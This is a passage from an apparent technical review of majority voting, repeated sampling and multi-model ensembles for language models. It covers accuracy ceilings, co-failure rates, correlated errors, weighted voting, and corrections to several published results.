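*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the "modal ceiling", after the mode, the most common value. The name fits when N is large, but for small N a vote can do better than the ceiling, as the 70–30 mixture will show. A different model or prompt might move the limit, since either can change which answer is most likely, but a more careful counting program would not.

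With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win even when q is below one half, if the wrong votes are split among several answers. It can also lose to one popular wrong answer. If the right answer has probability 44% and one wrong answer has 46%, accuracy on that question tends to zero as the number of calls grows. But it might take up to 10,000 calls to tell the two apart with any confidence, so at ordinary panel sizes the result is close to a coin toss.

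Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues separate these effects with two numbers for each question. *Bewilderment*, η, is the probability that a call gives one of many scattered wrong answers. *Deceptiveness*, δ, is the probability that a call which avoids those gives the leading wrong answer. The right answer then has probability (1−η)(1−δ) and the leading wrong one (1−η)δ. They prove that as calls are added, accuracy on the question tends to 1 if δ is below one half and to 0 if it is above, whatever the value of η. A higher η only means that the vote needs more calls. With η = 0.7 and δ = 0.4, a single call is right 18% of the time and gives the leading wrong answer 12% of the time, so a large enough vote is almost always right. With a lead of only six points, that may take several hundred calls.

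In their experiments, the benefit of voting depended on the kind of question. When 50 copies of Llama-3-70B did arithmetic without showing their working, the vote was no more accurate than a single call. Voting helped when the model could write out its steps. One possible explanation is that written reasoning spreads the errors over more wrong answers, so the right answer gets the most votes more often. When a smaller Llama model extracted three facts from the notes of heart-surgery patients, voting raised accuracy from 85% to 89% on one and from 70% to 74% on another, but left the third at 94%.

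### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The mixture of 70% easy questions (q = 0.8) and 30% hard ones (q = 0.4) has two possible answers to every question. Its accuracy at each panel size is a weighted average of two Condorcet curves, one rising and one falling:

| Calls (N) | Easy questions (q = 0.8) | Hard questions (q = 0.4) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.6800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.7328 |
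| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 0.7547 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.290 | 0.7636 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.267 | 0.7663 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.247 | 0.7658 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.7000 |

Accuracy peaks at nine calls and then declines, to about 72% at 51 calls and 71% at 101, more than six points below the peak. Someone who measured this system only at one, three, five and nine calls would see diminishing returns and might expect accuracy to level off a little above 77%.

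The increment formula for two more votes shows where the turn comes. Write α for the share of easy questions, $p_1$ for their success rate and $p_2$ for the success rate of the hard ones. Going from 2n−1 calls to 2n+1 changes accuracy on the whole test by

$$\binom{2n-1}{n}\Bigl\{\alpha\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^n(2p_1-1)-(1-\alpha)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^n(1-2p_2)\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. The change is positive as long as

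$$\frac{\alpha\,(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)} \;>\; \left[\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]^n .$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.42/0.06 = 7 and the ratio in brackets is 0.24/0.16 = 1.5. The first five powers of 1.5 are roughly 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6. Only the fifth exceeds 7, so the first four steps raise accuracy and the fifth, from nine calls to eleven, lowers it. Every later step also lowers it because the right-hand side keeps growing.

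Extra votes can change the result only when the existing vote is close. The model's accuracy on the easy questions is 0.8, far from one half, so those votes soon become lopsided and adding more gains little. Its accuracy on the hard questions is 0.4, which is closer to one half, so those votes stay close for longer and the losses continue after the gains have nearly stopped. Going from one call to three gains 6.7 points from the easy questions and loses 1.4 on the hard ones. Going from nine to eleven gains 0.55 points and loses 0.60.

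Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for n gives the best number of calls:

$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\dfrac{\alpha(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)}}{\ln\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}},$$

rounded to the nearest odd number. Here it is 9.6, which rounds to nine.

This result goes back to Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, who derived the formula for $N^*$ and classified the possible shapes of the curve. The classification uses a threshold for the share of easy questions, 1−1/t, where

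$$t = 1+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)\left(\tfrac12-p_2\right)}{p_1(1-p_1)\left(p_1-\tfrac12\right)}.$$

The first step, from one call to three, raises accuracy exactly when α is above this threshold. What happens later depends on whether the bracketed ratio is above or below 1, and it is above 1 exactly when $p_1+p_2$ exceeds 1, that is, when the hard questions are closer to even than the easy ones. Together these give four cases:

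| | α above 1−1/t | α below 1−1/t |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1+p_2>1$ | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout |
| $p_1+p_2<1$ | Rises throughout | Falls, then rises |

Chen and colleagues reverse the condition. In their theorem, when $p_1+p_2$ exceeds 1, accuracy rises and then falls if α is below 1−1/t, and rises throughout if α is above it. The NeurIPS version has the same wording. The error is in the proof, which treats $p_1(1-p_1)$ as larger than $p_2(1-p_2)$ when $p_1+p_2$ exceeds 1, although it is smaller. The 70–30 mixture is a counterexample. Its α is 0.7 and its threshold is one third, so by the printed theorem its accuracy would never fall.

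The paper's simulations fit the corrected condition. Success rates of 0.85 and 0.4 give a threshold of 0.35, and accuracy rose and then fell on simulated tests with 40% to 60% easy questions. The printed formula for the best N is correct, and only its condition needs reversing. If α were below the threshold, the formula would give a number below two, which means a single call.

Accuracy can eventually fall below that of a single call. If easy and hard questions are equally common, with the same success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, one call is right 60% of the time. Majority voting peaks at 63% with five calls, then falls toward 50% as more calls are added.

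Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, AVeriTeC, the model chooses among four verdicts for each claim. On 500 of these claims, the vote's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. For a claim that all US ballots arriving after election day would be thrown out, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and "not enough evidence" 56% of the time, so a large vote was bound to get it wrong. On the high-school physics questions in the MMLU benchmark, more votes helped on 53% of the questions and hurt on the other 47%. Chen and colleagues also fitted a curve to the accuracy at a few numbers of calls, up to 100, and it closely predicted the accuracy at other numbers of calls.

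How often this happens with newer models is less clear. At large N, only questions near an even split still change, so accuracy rises if more of them lie just above one half and falls if more lie just below. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) covers 11 open-weight models and describes accuracy as generally increasing with N, with the results of Chen and colleagues among the few exceptions. Accuracy probably levels off in most cases and falls visibly only in unusual ones.

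### What two calls per question reveal

Finding q for every question would take many calls. Liu works out how much one can learn from two. Take a set of questions with known answers and two possible outcomes, call the model twice on each, and record two figures: μ, the share of calls that are right, and ν, the share of questions on which both calls are right. Because the calls are independent given q, μ estimates the average of q and ν the average of q². The correlation between the two calls is then

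$$\rho=\frac{\nu-\mu^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

It is 0 if every question has the same q, and 1 if the model repeats its first success or failure every time.

Infinitely many distributions of q share the same μ and ν. For each panel size, Liu finds the ones that make the vote most and least accurate. The search is manageable because only three totals are fixed: the overall probability, μ and ν. If a distribution puts weight on four or more values of q, one can shift weight among them without changing those totals, and keep shifting in whichever direction helps until one value has no weight left. The extremes therefore occur at distributions with at most three values of q, which a computer can find quickly.

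For three votes there is an exact formula. A three-call majority is right with probability 3q²−2q³, so the only unknown is the average of q³, and μ and ν confine that to a range. The result is

$$\nu+\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}\;\le\; S_3\;\le\; 3\nu-\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}.$$

When μ is above one half, three votes beat one for every distribution that fits the data exactly when

$$\rho<1-\frac{1}{2\mu}.$$

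In the recorded pairs, questions with one right and one wrong call must be more than twice as common as questions with two wrong calls. A single call per question could never give such a guarantee, because any average accuracy is compatible with a model that gives the same answer each time it is asked a question.

The 70–30 mixture has μ = 0.68, ν = 0.496 and ρ = 0.15. The condition requires ρ below 0.26, so three votes are certain to help. The formula puts their accuracy between 70.8% and 76.4%, and the true figure is 73.3%. But with the same μ and ν, the infinite-vote limit could lie anywhere from 49% to 100%, because it depends only on which side of one half each q falls. Moving a group of questions from 0.49 to 0.51 hardly changes the results of two calls, but it moves the group's accuracy in the limit from 0 to 1. A small pilot can therefore justify going from one call to three, but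 it is poor evidence of the accuracy that voting converges to.

Liu tested the method with three small models, Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, on two sets of yes-or-no questions. QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. In two held-out settings, the two-call data gave guaranteed minimum gains from three votes of 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, at 95% confidence. A third call on 1,024 examples from each setting then showed actual gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. The guarantees held, but they were only about a fifth of the actual gains because they allowed for every possible distribution as well as for sampling error.

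The bounds were more decisive in ruling out gains. The accuracy of a three-call majority vote can differ from that of a single call by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. With Qwen on QNLI at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), two calls disagreed on about 0.6% of the examples. Allowing for sampling error, the gain was at most 0.46 percentage points for three calls and 0.47 for five. Qwen had the highest single-call accuracy of the three models on both tasks, and it could gain the least from voting.

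More random sampling can increase the gain from voting. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on QQP made single calls less accurate and less alike, but raised the gain from five votes from −0.06 to +2.57 points. On QNLI, Phi at a high temperature trailed Llama at a low one by 0.86 points with one call each, but led by 1.04 points with five. A developer who picks a model by its single-call score and then adds voting could therefore pick the wrong one. These differences are small, however, and come from small models on short yes-or-no tasks. On GSM8K, with nine calls per problem, Liu recorded gains from voting, but the two-call bounds could not establish their sign.

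When a question has many possible answers and the plurality wins, the lower bounds still hold because a right answer with more than half the votes always wins. The upper bounds fail because a right answer can also win with less than half.

### Reaching the limit with fewer calls

Komiyama and colleagues study the large-N limit directly and call it "best-of-∞". They collected at least 80 answers from each model to each problem in four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, and treated the most common answer as the one an endless vote would return. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in this limit was 90.0%, meaning that the right answer was the most common one on 27 of the 30 problems. The figure for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was 73.0%.

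These figures are estimates, and they are least reliable when the top two answers are almost equally likely. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* gives a rule of thumb by which 80 samples may not reliably identify the most likely answer if its lead is under about 22 percentage points. On a 30-problem test, misidentifying that answer for one problem can shift the limit by more than three percentage points. Komiyama and colleagues also dropped answers that their program could not parse, which they note favours some of the weaker models.

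They propose varying the number of calls with the problem. After each new answer, the program computes how strongly the votes so far support the hypothesis that the current leader is the model's true most common answer, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops when the evidence passes a set threshold or the budget runs out. If the first three answers agree, it may stop there, but if they differ, it makes more calls. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, an average of three calls matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. Computation fell less than the number of calls did, because the problems on which the program stops early tend to have short answers.

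*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, pursues the same goal with a rule that also uses the model's past behaviour. Such methods change how fast a vote approaches its limit, but not the limit itself. Komiyama and colleagues prove that their own procedure returns the model's most common answer with certainty as the budget and the threshold grow. That answer is wrong on three of the 30 AIME problems.

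### Right answers that a vote never returns

Majority voting may level off far below what a model can produce. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 problems from the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH. A single call solves an average problem 27% of the time. Majority voting levels off near 43%, while coverage reaches 98%. The vote settles on the right answer for about 55 problems, and for some 70 others the model produces the right answer at least once, but that answer never wins the vote.

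This happens because the problems vary in difficulty. If every problem had q = 0.27, ten calls would give 96% coverage. The measured figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even a problem with q = 0.001 has a better than 99% chance of yielding at least one right answer in 5,000 calls. But those calls would contain only about five right answers, so any wrong answer that appeared six times would outvote them. The problem would count toward coverage even though a vote would practically always get it wrong.

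*When More Sampling Hurts* uses the term "identifiability gap" for this difference, which consists of the solvable problems whose correct answer a vote never returns. It concludes that only a small number of samples is worth drawing for a vote, on the order of the number of answers among which the model's samples are really split. Without a way to recognise the right answer, drawing more samples only enlarges a set that already contains it.

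Suppose the inputs count as good whenever at least one of the N answers is right. Majority voting then has an aggregator error of about 0.56, meaning it returns a wrong answer on more than half of the problems where a right one was available. This error grows with N because coverage keeps rising after the vote's accuracy has stalled, so premise 3 of the final-step bound fails in the unhelpful direction. These figures should not be applied to current models. GPT-OSS-20B reaches 90% by voting on harder problems than these, and a better selection rule can recover little when the right answer is nearly always the most frequent one.

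### Voting on very small steps

Reported error rates are close to zero for some systems that rely on majority voting. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake, using a vote to choose every move. This is compatible with a limit on the accuracy of voting if the right answer is the model's most likely answer at every step. The limit is the share of questions for which that is true, which in this case would be 100%.

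MAKER's rule, which accepts a move once it is k votes ahead, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a call gives the right move with probability p and one particular wrong move otherwise. Each vote shifts the lead by one, and a standard result on random walks gives the probability that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}.$$

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate per step is about one in a million, so a million-step task would finish without error about 36% of the time. Each extra vote of margin cuts the error rate by a factor of 99, so raising k to 4 lowers it to one in a hundred million and raises the chance of an error-free run to 99%.

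Now suppose one of the million steps has p = 0.4. The wrong move wins that step 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% of the time with k = 10, so raising k makes failure more likely, however reliable the other 999,999 steps are. MAKER's error-free run is therefore strong evidence that the model it used had no such steps, or at most very few.

Small steps make the premise plausible. A model asked for a thousand moves at once will almost certainly make a mistake, so the complete right answer has a tiny q and may never appear twice. Asked for one move in a clearly described position, the same model may be right 99% of the time. Splitting the task replaces one question whose q is far below one half with many whose q is far above it, and voting works well on those.

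Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, which sells software for building AI agents, apply the idea to office work such as checking invoices, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. A planning module splits each task into small actions, and each action goes to five calls spread over models from three vendors. A program groups outputs that mean the same thing, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer, and the largest group wins. If the vote is contested, the system adds calls, up to thirteen. The paper reports that individual calls fail on 5% of the actions, that five-way voting cuts this to 0.11%, and that the full system reaches 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing.

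The paper explicitly assumes that errors are independent, that each call is wrong less than half the time, and that wrong calls do not tend towards the same answer. Under those assumptions, its arithmetic is correct. Five independent calls with a 5% error rate give a wrong majority 0.116% of the time, and thirteen give one about once in a million.

The argument fails at its assumption that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. They give a formula for correlated errors in which all the calls are right or wrong together with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. With ρ = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the overall error is about 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported 3.4 per million. The paper nevertheless concludes that eleven calls could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, apparently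 because it solved the formula for 1−ρ instead of ρ. By the same formula, eleven calls miss the target even with no correlation, and thirteen can tolerate a correlation of about 0.00005.

The reported error rates are also very close to what the theory of independent errors predicts, and the headline figure of 3.4 per million exactly matches the industrial target. Confirming that rate would require checking well over a million actions. Until someone publishes such a check, it is safer to treat the figure as a design goal. It is more believable that five votes reduce errors, though perhaps not by the reported factor of 45, because voting should work best on small, well-defined actions.

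The paper reports that voting still failed when the action was ambiguous or needed specialised knowledge that none of the models had, which agrees with the theory of the limit. In those cases the most likely answer is wrong, so going from five calls to thirteen would only make the vote more likely to choose it. In the breakdown by component, splitting the tasks did not by itself reduce the error rate per action, which stayed at 5% until voting was added.

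The Towers of Hanoi is easy to split into steps because a known rule determines the right move in every position. An office task or a research problem has no such rule, so someone or something has to decide what the steps are. In the system of Patel and colleagues, the planning module decides this once, before any voting starts. If it leaves out a necessary step, the finished task will be wrong even if every later vote is unanimous and correct.

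## Errors that different agents share

Repeated calls to one model tend to fail on the same questions, so mixing models may improve accuracy. Patel and colleagues spread their votes over three vendors for this reason. Mixing helps only where the models fail on different questions. When every model fails on the same question, the aggregator has no right answer to return, which limits accuracy even if the aggregator itself never makes a mistake.

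### The co-failure bound

The *co-failure rate*, β, is the share of questions on which every agent in the pool is wrong. A rule that always returns one of the agents' answers gets all of those questions wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1−β. This bound holds however the rule chooses an answer, and whether or not the agents' errors are independent.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) applies the bound to votes, routers (which send each question to one model) and cascades (which try a cheap model first and pass doubtful questions to a stronger one). The idea is older than language models, and Chen credits it to earlier work on combining classifiers.

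1−β is the pool's coverage when each agent answers once. If a selection rule returns a right answer with probability r whenever one is available, its accuracy is r(1−β). With β = 5% and r = 95%, accuracy is about 90%. Adding an agent cannot raise β, and lowers it if the new agent solves a question that all the others got wrong. The bound 1−β therefore applies only to a particular pool, and adding a different model may raise it.

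Some aggregators are not limited by the bound, because they can return an answer that no agent gave. A language model that writes its own answer can do this, and so can an average. If the true value is 100 and two agents estimate 90 and 110, both are wrong but their mean is right. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a third way, in which each agent reports how strongly it favours each option. An option that is no agent's first choice can then receive the most support.

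Debate is a less clear case because agents may change their answers between rounds. The bound then applies to their final-round answers, which can be better or worse than their first ones. *One axis no brake* reports that when most agents start out wrong, debate turns the shared mistake into a confident consensus. In its multiple-choice experiments, neither more agents nor more varied models fixed this.

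### The correlation floor for averages

When agents return numbers and the aggregator averages them, the effect of shared errors has an exact formula. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the standard model. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean adds up N variances and N(N−1) covariances and divides by N²:

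$$\frac{Nv+N(N-1)\rho v}{N^2}=\frac{v\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;\rho v.$$

Averaging the answers of N agents cancels only the part of the error that differs from agent to agent. If each agent's error has variance v and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error falls toward ρv as N grows. If the errors were independent, it would be v/N, which falls toward zero.

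N agents whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ are worth N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ = 0.25, four agents are worth 2.3 independent ones, ten are worth 3.1, and a hundred are worth 3.9. The limit is four, so the last ninety agents together add less than one independent agent.

The same problem occurs in multiversion software, where several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that if some inputs are harder than others for every team, separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce. In political science, Ladha showed in 1992 that a jury's majority vote can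 still be more accurate than a single juror when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough.

### Why pairwise correlation does not determine β

For three or more agents, the correlation between pairs does not determine the co-failure rate.

Let three agents each be wrong half the time, and write 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In every version of the example, two fair coins decide whether the first two agents are wrong. The versions differ only in the third agent:

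- A third coin decides, so all three agents are independent.
- The third agent is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right. This is the *exclusive-or* of the first two. The possible patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4.
- The third agent is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The patterns are 001, 010, 100 and 111, again with probability 1/4 each.

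Pick any two agents in any version, and the four combinations of right and wrong are equally likely. Every pair is uncorrelated, and no study of pairs could tell the versions apart. Yet the results for the whole panel are very different:

| Third agent | All three wrong (β) | Best possible selection | Majority vote, two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 100% | 25% |
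| Opposite of exclusive-or | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

The pool with the highest ceiling also has the least accurate majority vote. With the exclusive-or agent, at least one agent is always right, but three times out of four the other two outvote it. With the opposite rule, all three agents fail together on one pattern in four, and the vote is right on the rest. Pairwise figures give an upper limit on β, since all three agents can't be wrong together more often than any two of them are. Here β could be anything up to 1/4.

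Large pools behave the same way. Consider a pool in which every agent is right 70% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.25. In the model that Liu and colleagues use for yes-or-no questions, the agents are all right or all wrong together on a quarter of the questions and are independent on the rest. As the pool grows, majority-vote accuracy tends to 92.5% and β to 7.5%.

Now suppose that each question has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve, that raises or lowers every agent's chance of success together. With the same accuracy and pairwise correlation as before, the vote's accuracy approaches only about 80% as the pool grows, because on a fifth of the questions more than half of the agents fail. But β approaches zero, since each agent has some chance on even the hardest question and a large enough pool will contain one that succeeds. A better selection rule would therefore help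 this pool but not the previous one, even though ρ is 0.25 in both.

Shared outcomes also weaken the evidence that agreement provides, a risk that Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes for systems built on similar models. If five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, all give the same one of two answers, that answer is right 98.6% of the time. If they share one outcome on a quarter of the questions and answer the rest independently, a unanimous answer is right only about 80% of the time. As more agents join, the accuracy of a unanimous answer falls toward 70%, the accuracy of one agent, because a very large group is almost never unanimous unless its agents share an outcome.

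### Sixty-seven models and a faulty answer key

Chen set out to measure β directly, with 67 models from 21 providers. The pool ran from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open-weight models. The study appeared in June 2026 with sizeable co-failure rates on mathematics, programming and free-response science questions. Nearly all of them were mistakes in the evaluation. Chen corrected them in September on the study's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026):

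| Questions | Every model wrong, June | Every model wrong, after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (its hardest level) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competitive programming (18 models in June) | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed academic subjects) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

On MATH-500, 16 of the 17 questions had grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" that no response could match, and the other involved a truncated answer. Some programming problems accept several correct outputs and needed special checkers. The GPQA questions were originally multiple choice, and most of the ten that every model failed could not be answered without the options. Even the one remaining failure, on MMLU-Pro, is doubtful because reviewers judged the question ambiguous.

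The June figures had seemed to confirm that pairwise correlation misses shared blind spots. For MATH-500, Chen fitted a model in which one difficulty per question moves all the agents together, as in the bell-curve example. It predicted that all the agents would fail together on 2.1% of the questions. A version fitted to each pair's correlation separately predicted 2.3%. The observed rate was 5.2%. The first model's prediction was accurate for two agents but fell further short as the pool grew, and with all 67 agents the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

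A faulty answer key produces exactly this pattern. If a question's reference answer can't be matched, every model fails it, however many there are, while the predicted rate of all models failing together keeps falling as the pool grows. The common cause of the excess was therefore in the benchmark, and the excess is no longer evidence that leading models share blind spots on these tests. The exclusive-or argument still holds because it doesn't depend on these data.

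Chen also proposes using β to decide whether a combined system is worth building. Every model answers the same sample of questions, and the evaluator counts the ones that all of them miss and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a rate estimated from a count. With 17 failures in 330, the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and its lower end would give a certified ceiling of 97% on the accuracy of any selection rule. With no failures in 330, the interval runs from zero to 1.1%, so there is no certified ceiling, but a small co-failure rate remains possible.

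The most that any selection rule can add to the best single model is

$$(1-\beta)-\text{best model's accuracy}=P(\text{best model wrong})-\beta.$$

A small β therefore leaves room for improvement only if the best model still makes mistakes. On MATH-500, the corrected grading raised the best model's score from 83.6% to 98.8% and reduced the largest possible gain from 11.2 percentage points to 1.2. After allowing for sampling error and for picking the best of 67 models on the same data, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* cannot rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points.

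There was more to gain on MMLU-Pro. In a pool of 15 models, the best model answered 85% of 200 questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 97%. But when Chen tested majority voting in all 455 possible groups of three, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

Routing did little better. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, a perfect router could have gained 4.4 points. A trained router captured 9% of that, with a confidence interval that included zero. GPT-5-mini was shown each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it sent all the questions to the same model. These figures predate the audit and include MATH-500 questions, so the grading defects may have affected them.

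Combining different models did help when they were about equally good. Chen took six models with MMLU-Pro accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared groups of three different models with three samples from the best one. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for samples from one model. The mixed groups were 2.7 points more accurate on average and were ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, under the June grading, their advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

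### Different agents or more agents

Using models from different providers does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over three wrong options, the figure would be 33%. Shared architectures and providers increased the correlation, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differed.

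Agents can share errors even when their co-failure rate is near zero. If most of a pool chooses the same wrong answer but one model gets the question right, a vote fails although a perfect selector would succeed.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared adding agents with varying them. They used three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. In the uniform systems all the agents ran the same model with the same prompt. In the most varied ones they differed in both the model and the persona in the prompt, such as "an expert mathematician". These were the average accuracies:

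| System | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 identical agents | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 2 agents with different models and personas | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Best result with different models and personas, up to 16 agents | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Diversity probably doesn't explain the striking result for two agents. If a coin flip settles ties, a pair is exactly as accurate as the average of its two members. So either the two agents were individually better than the typical uniform agent, or the tie-breaking rule favoured the better one. The first is quite possible, since the figure for identical agents is an average over all three models, including weak ones. On GSM8K, the study's single-agent baseline scored 50.8% while two agents with the same persona scored 86.5%, a jump that two votes alone are unlikely to produce.

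The evidence for diversity is stronger in the larger systems, because votes can cancel errors there. Performance levelled off at about four identical agents but kept improving up to about eight varied ones. Even so, the fair comparison for a mixed team is its strongest model, sampled the same number of times. Yang and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models or to agents that use tools.

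Measurements from one study suggest that giving agents different personas changes how they write more than which questions they get wrong, so varied wording is a poor guide to varied errors. The researchers converted each agent's output to a vector and estimated how many distinct directions the vectors covered, with 1 meaning that all the outputs were alike. On the science benchmark ARC, giving voting agents different personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Using different models raised the number only to 1.25 but raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

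Iyengar finds that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across the 128 MATH problems, and that both models succeed less than 5% of the time on 38 of them. If the models failed independently, the expected gain from mixing them would be five points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Iyengar also proves that moving some calls to a second model improves coverage only if that model does better on the problems the first still fails after all its attempts, so the second model's accuracy on those problems matters more than its overall accuracy.

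Some failures also remain with a wider pool of agents. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing 500 real software issues, and Iyengar counts 26 that none of 175 submitted systems resolved. Selecting among these systems' solutions could therefore resolve at most 94.8% of the issues. Another 41 issues were each resolved by at least one system but fewer than 5% of them, so a vote would almost certainly miss those too.

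After the MATH-500 correction, it would be rash to call all 26 unsolved issues a shared blind spot, because programming benchmarks also contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes an audit in which a filter flagged 286 potentially broken tasks for closer review. Finding out how many of the 26 issues are beyond the agents requires reading the issues and their tests.

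### Recovering part of the loss with better weights

Equal votes waste information when some agents are better than others. A rule that accounts for these differences can recover some of what a plain majority loses, but the co-failure bound still applies.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best possible weights when the agents' accuracies are known. For a question with K options, an agent with accuracy x gets the weight

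$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

An agent that guesses at random has x = 1/K and a weight of zero. With two options, a 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% agent has a weight of 0.41. Two 60% partners can't outvote the 90% agent, so accuracy stays at 90%, whereas with equal votes it drops to 79%. Two 80% partners have weights of 1.39 each and can together outvote the 90% agent, which raises the group's accuracy to 92.8%. The weighted vote beats every member unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

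Estimating agents' accuracies normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues avoid this by looking at how well the agents' answers predict one another. A program estimates these predictions by recording, over many unlabelled questions, how often one agent picks each option when another picks a given one. The agents don't make the predictions themselves, although the method is usually described that way.

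The rule *inverse surprising popularity* calculates how many votes each option would be expected to receive if each agent had given a different answer from the one it gave. It returns the option whose actual vote count exceeds that expectation by the most. Suppose two agents are always right and two flip coins between two options. A quarter of the time both coin-flippers are wrong and the vote is tied, so breaking ties at random lowers majority accuracy to 87.5%. Inverse surprising popularity is right every time, because in the records the two reliable agents always agree with each other, while each coin-flipper agrees with any other agent only half the time.

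Ai and colleagues tested the rule on four models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. They also tried the optimal weights, with accuracies estimated from the agents' agreement. The tasks were to predict which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), to answer academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and to predict which women will drop out of a maternal-health phone programme (ARMMAN):

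| Task | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Estimated optimal weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Both rules beat the majority vote on every task, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The estimated optimal weights also beat the best single model by about half a point on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN. Inverse surprising popularity beats it by as much on ARMMAN but by only about 0.1 points on UltraFeedback. Both rules score below the best single model on MMLU.

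The theory behind the rules also covers only some cases. The basic theorems assume that the agents' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed. Ai and colleagues relax this to allow for easy and hard questions, but their relaxed model still assumes that every agent favours the right answer over each wrong one on every question. Under that assumption, the accuracy of a majority vote would approach 100% anyway with enough agents. The model leaves out questions with a popular wrong answer, where shared errors do the most damage. The theorem for inverse surprising popularity concerns the right answer's average lead over the other options, and a larger average lead does not guarantee higher accuracy.

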